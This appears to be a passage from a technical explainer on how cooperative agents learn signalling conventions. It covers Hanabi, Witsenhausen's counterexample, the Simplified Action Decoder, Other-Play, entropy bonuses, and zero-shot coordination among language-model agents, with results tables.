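Suppose the game has just begun and the partner's only red card is a red 1, in fifth position. Agent 1 says that the fifth card is red. Three of the ten red cards are 1s, so a partner who takes the hint literally estimates about a 30% chance that the card is playable, and keeps it. If the two agents have a convention that a colour hint about a single card means "play it", the partner plays it and the team scores a point.

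The cards and the hint are the same in both cases, but the hint earns a point only with the partner who knows the convention. An agent that rates hints by what they literally reveal would say that the fifth card is a 1, which is enough while every stack is empty. Later in the game, the literal approach takes more hints. If the red stack has reached 2 and the partner holds the red 3, the partner needs a colour hint and a rank hint to be sure of the card, but with a convention, one hint is enough.

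*Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) uses a smaller game to measure this extra value. Two players each receive a private card, 1 or 2. Player 1 chooses one of three actions, and player 2 sees that action before choosing. If both always choose the second action, they earn 8 whatever the cards are. If player 1's action reveals its card to player 2, they can earn 10 for every deal.

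### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Control theorists had studied actions that carry information long before Hanabi. Radner proved that agent-by-agent optimality is enough for team optimality in certain teams where no agent's action affects what another observes. In 1968, Hans Witsenhausen constructed a two-step problem in which the first agent's action affects what the second observes.

The state starts at x₀, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Controller 1 sees x₀ exactly and moves the state to x₁, which adds a penalty of k²(x₁ − x₀)². Controller 2 sees x₁ plus random noise with standard deviation 1, and can subtract any number from the state without penalty. The team's penalty also includes the square of the state after this subtraction, so controller 2 is in effect guessing x₁.

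With quadratic costs and normal noise, a single controller that remembered everything would do best with a linear rule, which multiplies each observation by a constant. The usual test case has σ = 5 and k = 0.2. If controller 1 leaves the state alone, controller 2's best guess has an average squared error of 25/26, or 0.96. If controller 1 cancels the state completely, its control cost is 0.04 × 25 = 1. No linear rule between these two has a total cost below about 0.96.

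Controller 1 does much better by rounding, for example by moving every positive state to +5 and every negative state to −5. The average cost of these moves is 0.40. Controller 2 can almost always distinguish +5 from −5 despite the noise, so it removes nearly all of the remaining state. *Joint Communication and Control* (2024) describes this as sending a more distinguishable signal. With seven steps, the cost falls to 0.1712, according to *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025).

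The best pair of linear rules is still a Nash equilibrium, one in which neither controller uses actions to signal. If controller 2 uses a linear rule, controller 1 faces a quadratic cost, so its best response is linear. If controller 1 uses a linear rule, x₁ is normally distributed, so controller 2's best guess is also linear. Neither can improve alone, although together they could cut the cost by more than 80%.

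*The Exact Boundary of Linear Optimality in Witsenhausen's Counterexample* (Lu and Li, 2026) proves exactly when linear rules are optimal. When σ is at most ½, they are optimal for every k. At σ = 5, they are optimal only when k is at least about 1.98, where the penalty for moving the state outweighs the benefit of signalling. Below the boundary, every optimal rule for controller 1 is nonlinear and cannot be written as finitely many polynomial pieces, so the seven-step rule is only an approximation.

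Grover and Sahai (2010) show in *Is Witsenhausen's counterexample a relevant toy?* that rounding rules can beat linear ones by an arbitrarily large factor even when the noise is bounded or chosen by an adversary, rather than normal. They argue that the core difficulty remains even if the controllers have a separate communication channel.

### Why random exploration does special harm

In the penalty game, a partner's exploration distorts an agent's estimates of the rewards. In Hanabi, it also makes the partner's hints less reliable, because the agent can't tell a deliberate hint from a random one.

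Suppose that agent 1 has 20 possible moves and uses one particular hint to mean "play your first card", and that the right situation for this hint arises on one turn in 100. Agent 1 explores with probability ε = 0.1, so it makes any given move at random with probability 0.005. On any turn, the probability that it gives the hint in the right situation is 0.01 × 0.905 = 0.00905, and the probability that it gives the hint in a wrong one is 0.99 × 0.005 = 0.00495. The partner should therefore treat the hint as only 65% likely to be correct, and this figure falls as the right situation becomes rarer. If a wrong play loses a life, the partner may learn to ignore the hint, and agent 1 then has no reason to give it.

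An earlier method, the Bayesian Action Decoder, kept exploration from making actions less informative by exploring over whole prescriptions, like those of the coordinator in the tiger problem. It had to track a shared belief throughout the game, which took a lot of computation.

Hu and Foerster's Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) gives each agent two actions per turn during training. The agent plays the exploratory action in the game, and its partners receive, as an extra input, the greedy action it would have taken without exploring. In the example, they would know for certain whether agent 1 meant the hint. After training, the agents stop exploring, so their partners see the greedy action directly and no longer need the extra input. Training has to be centralized because agents that learned separately could not pass each other their greedy actions.

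In the small card game, independent Q-learners averaged about 9.5, and adding the greedy action raised this to 9.97. In Hanabi, the gain depended on the number of players. These are mean scores over 13 training runs. SAD adds the greedy-action input to VDN:

| Players | Independent Q-learning | VDN | SAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.77 | 23.83 | 23.87 |
| 3 | 23.02 | 23.71 | 23.69 |
| 4 | 21.99 | 23.03 | 23.27 |
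| 5 | 20.60 | 21.18 | 22.06 |

With two players, even independent learners come close to the maximum score, although these learners shared network parameters. One possible reason for SAD's small advantage is that the agents explored very little. Each group of simulated games explored at its own fixed rate, between one move in 10 and one in 100 million, and about half explored less than once in 30,000 moves. The best two-player agent, which also learned to predict whether its own cards were playable, averaged 24.08 points and got a perfect score in 56% of games.

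### Self-play and cross-play

All those scores come from self-play, in which agents play with the partners they trained with. In cross-play, an agent plays with a partner from a separate training run. Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, define the cross-play score of two teams A and B as

½ (score of A's player 1 with B's player 2 + score of B's player 1 with A's player 2)

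The gap between the average self-play and cross-play scores measures how far the agents rely on conventions that only their own partners know.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the gap with a small game. Alice sees a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. The team gets 10 for a right answer and −10 for a wrong one. Alice can switch a light on or off, which doesn't change the reward, or show Bob the animal, which lowers it by 3. Either of them can also end the game for a reward of 1.

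"On means cat" and "on means dog" are both optimal conventions, worth 10 each. But if Alice follows one and Bob the other, they earn −10, even though each is playing optimally for the partner it trained with. If strangers are equally likely to follow either convention, using the light earns 0 on average and showing Bob the animal earns 7. Showing the animal is therefore better for strangers, although it earns less than a shared convention. It is also an equilibrium if Bob ends the game whenever he sees only the light.

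#### How much of the failure comes from hidden cards

Ties can cause failures even under full observation, as in the left-or-right game. *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) gives another example, in which two strangers each choose one of ten levers at the same time. They earn 1 if they match on any of nine levers and 0.9 if they match on the tenth. Self-play teams settle on one of the nine tied levers, so players from two such teams match only one time in nine, and their cross-play score is 0.11. The strangers would do better to choose the 0.9 lever, because it is the only one they can single out.

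Hanabi differs because the players take turns. If everyone could see their own cards, only one agent would have a choice to make in each state, so separate greedy choices could not clash. Two separately trained optimal players could each make any optimal move and still get the best possible score together. Likewise, if Bob could see the animal, he would earn 10 with any Alice. The cross-play failure in Hanabi would therefore not occur without hidden cards, which force the players to rely on signals. Separately trained players can then fail together because many codes for those signals are equally good.

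Hidden information alone does not hurt a trained team much. Using the light, Alice and Bob earn 10, the same as if both could see the animal.

### Other-Play

The Other-Play method trains agents to avoid choices that depend on arbitrary labels. A symmetry of a game is a relabelling that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged, such as swapping two colours in Hanabi. Self-play maximises the team's score J(π₁, π₂), while Other-Play maximises the average of J(π₁, φ(π₂)) over randomly chosen symmetries φ. In the lever game, a team that always pulls one particular 1-point lever scores 1/9 on this measure, and a team that pulls the 0.9 lever scores 0.9. In the animal game, either light convention scores 0 and showing the animal scores 7.

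In Hanabi, Hu and colleagues shuffled the colours separately for each agent in every training game. A code such as "red means play your first card" can't survive this, because the partner may see the red cards as blue. They trained 12 two-player agents with each method, using four network designs and three random seeds, and let every pair play 10,000 games:

| Method | Self-play | Cross-play |
|---|---|---|
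| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 |
| SAD with Other-Play | 23.93 | 15.32 |
| SAD with card prediction | 24.09 | 17.65 |
| SAD with card prediction and Other-Play | 24.06 | 22.07 |

The self-play scores hardly differ, but plain SAD agents almost always fail when paired with one another. In one pair, an agent used a particular colour hint to mean "discard your first card", but its partner took it to mean "play your second card". Predicting their own cards helped the agents because it encouraged them to act on the literal meaning of hints.

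Other-Play removes only the conventions that depend on labels. One agent used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card". Shuffling the colours leaves that convention intact, but a partner still has to know it. More generally, *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) proves that Other-Play can have several incompatible best solutions and doesn't choose between them consistently.

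Hu and colleagues also recruited 20 members of a board game club, familiar with Hanabi but not experts. Each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent, averaging 15.75 points with the first and 9.15 with the second. In this test, teams kept their points after losing all their lives, which happened in 45% of games with the Other-Play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed only in their random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

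Wolski and colleagues tested whether such results depend on software details. In Yokai, another cooperative card game, Other-Play agents from 11 implementations averaged 4.85 when paired across implementations and 4.89 when paired within the same one. This suggests that Other-Play is not very sensitive to software details, though the experiment covered only one game and one underlying learning method.

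### Stronger bonuses for randomness

Forkel and colleagues found that ordinary independent PPO does better than the specialised methods if it has a large enough entropy bonus, the remedy from the last case. With a bonus weight of 0.01, two-player agents averaged 24.51 in self-play and 15.45 in cross-play. With a weight of 0.05, they averaged 24.48 and 24.45. Cross-play improved even more in bigger teams, from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four.

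Agents that store a separate probability for every history and follow the exact gradient provably reach the same joint policy from every starting point if the entropy bonus is strong enough. That policy doesn't depend on labels. After training, each agent always takes its most likely action. Noise during learning harms signals, but this is partly an advantage here because it makes an arbitrary code hard to establish.

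The method can also destroy good policies. Suppose Alice loses 8 instead of 3 by showing Bob the animal. Showing it then earns 2 if Bob always answers correctly, compared with 1 for ending the game. But it is the better choice only if Bob is right more than 95% of the time, up from 70% when the penalty is 3. A bonus strong enough to remove the arbitrary codes makes Bob too random, so Alice learns to end the game. In Yokai, the gap between self-play and cross-play closed only when the bonus was so strong that the agents played badly.

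### Language models and written conventions

In March 2025, *A Generalist Hanabi Agent* described large language models as far from solving Hanabi by themselves. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested 17 models that chose their moves one at a time, and the best two-player score was 17.5. Under its scoring, teams kept their points after losing all their lives.

Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, paired models in a version of the animal game in which showing the animal reduces the reward by 5. Gemini 3 Pro, as Alice, reasoned that "on" naturally means cat, while GPT-5.2, as Bob, reasoned that it naturally means dog. When GPT-5.2 was told that its partner was a copy of itself, it showed the animal in about 5% of games, down from 75%, and instead turned the light on regardless of which animal it saw. In a reduced version of Hanabi, the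 most common failures also came from conventions that only one player assumed, for example that every hinted card is worth playing. A short instruction to avoid arbitrary conventions made the models choose the safe option in the animal game, but it stopped them from forming useful conventions in games that give them time to do so.

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, had newer models write a program that plays Hanabi. Each model had two hours to test and revise its program in self-play, with the stated aim of playing well with strangers, and took no part in the games afterwards. In some runs it also received a written description of conventions that human players use. Chirra and colleagues then tested the programs with two kinds of outside partner: bots trained on records of human games, and a hand-written bot, Will-Hanabi, that follows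 those conventions. The table shows two-player scores:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | Human-trained bots | Will-Hanabi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, weak entropy bonus | 24.53 | 15.63 | 13.60 | 3.96 |
| PPO, strong entropy bonus | 24.48 | 24.43 | 11.64 | 4.41 |
| Claude Fable 5.1's program | 20.55 | 19.50 | 19.34 | 14.87 |
| The same, with written conventions | 21.81 | 20.80 | 18.17 | 20.25 |
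| Hybrid with GPT-6 Astra's program | 24.28 | 24.14 | 21.75 | 21.97 |

The PPO agents with the strong bonus coordinate almost perfectly with one another, but do worse with the human-trained bots than the agents with the weak bonus do. The strong-bonus runs all arrive at the same way of playing, which isn't the way people play. The programs are weaker in self-play but far better with outsiders, even without the written conventions. Part of this may come from what the models learned in training, since they could recall most of the conventions when asked.

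The hybrid trains a neural network in self-play with a strong entropy bonus and a penalty for departing from the program's moves. The penalty steers the network towards conventions that outsiders know, and the network learns to play them well. The hybrid scored 21.97 with Will-Hanabi, which scores 21.05 with a copy of itself.
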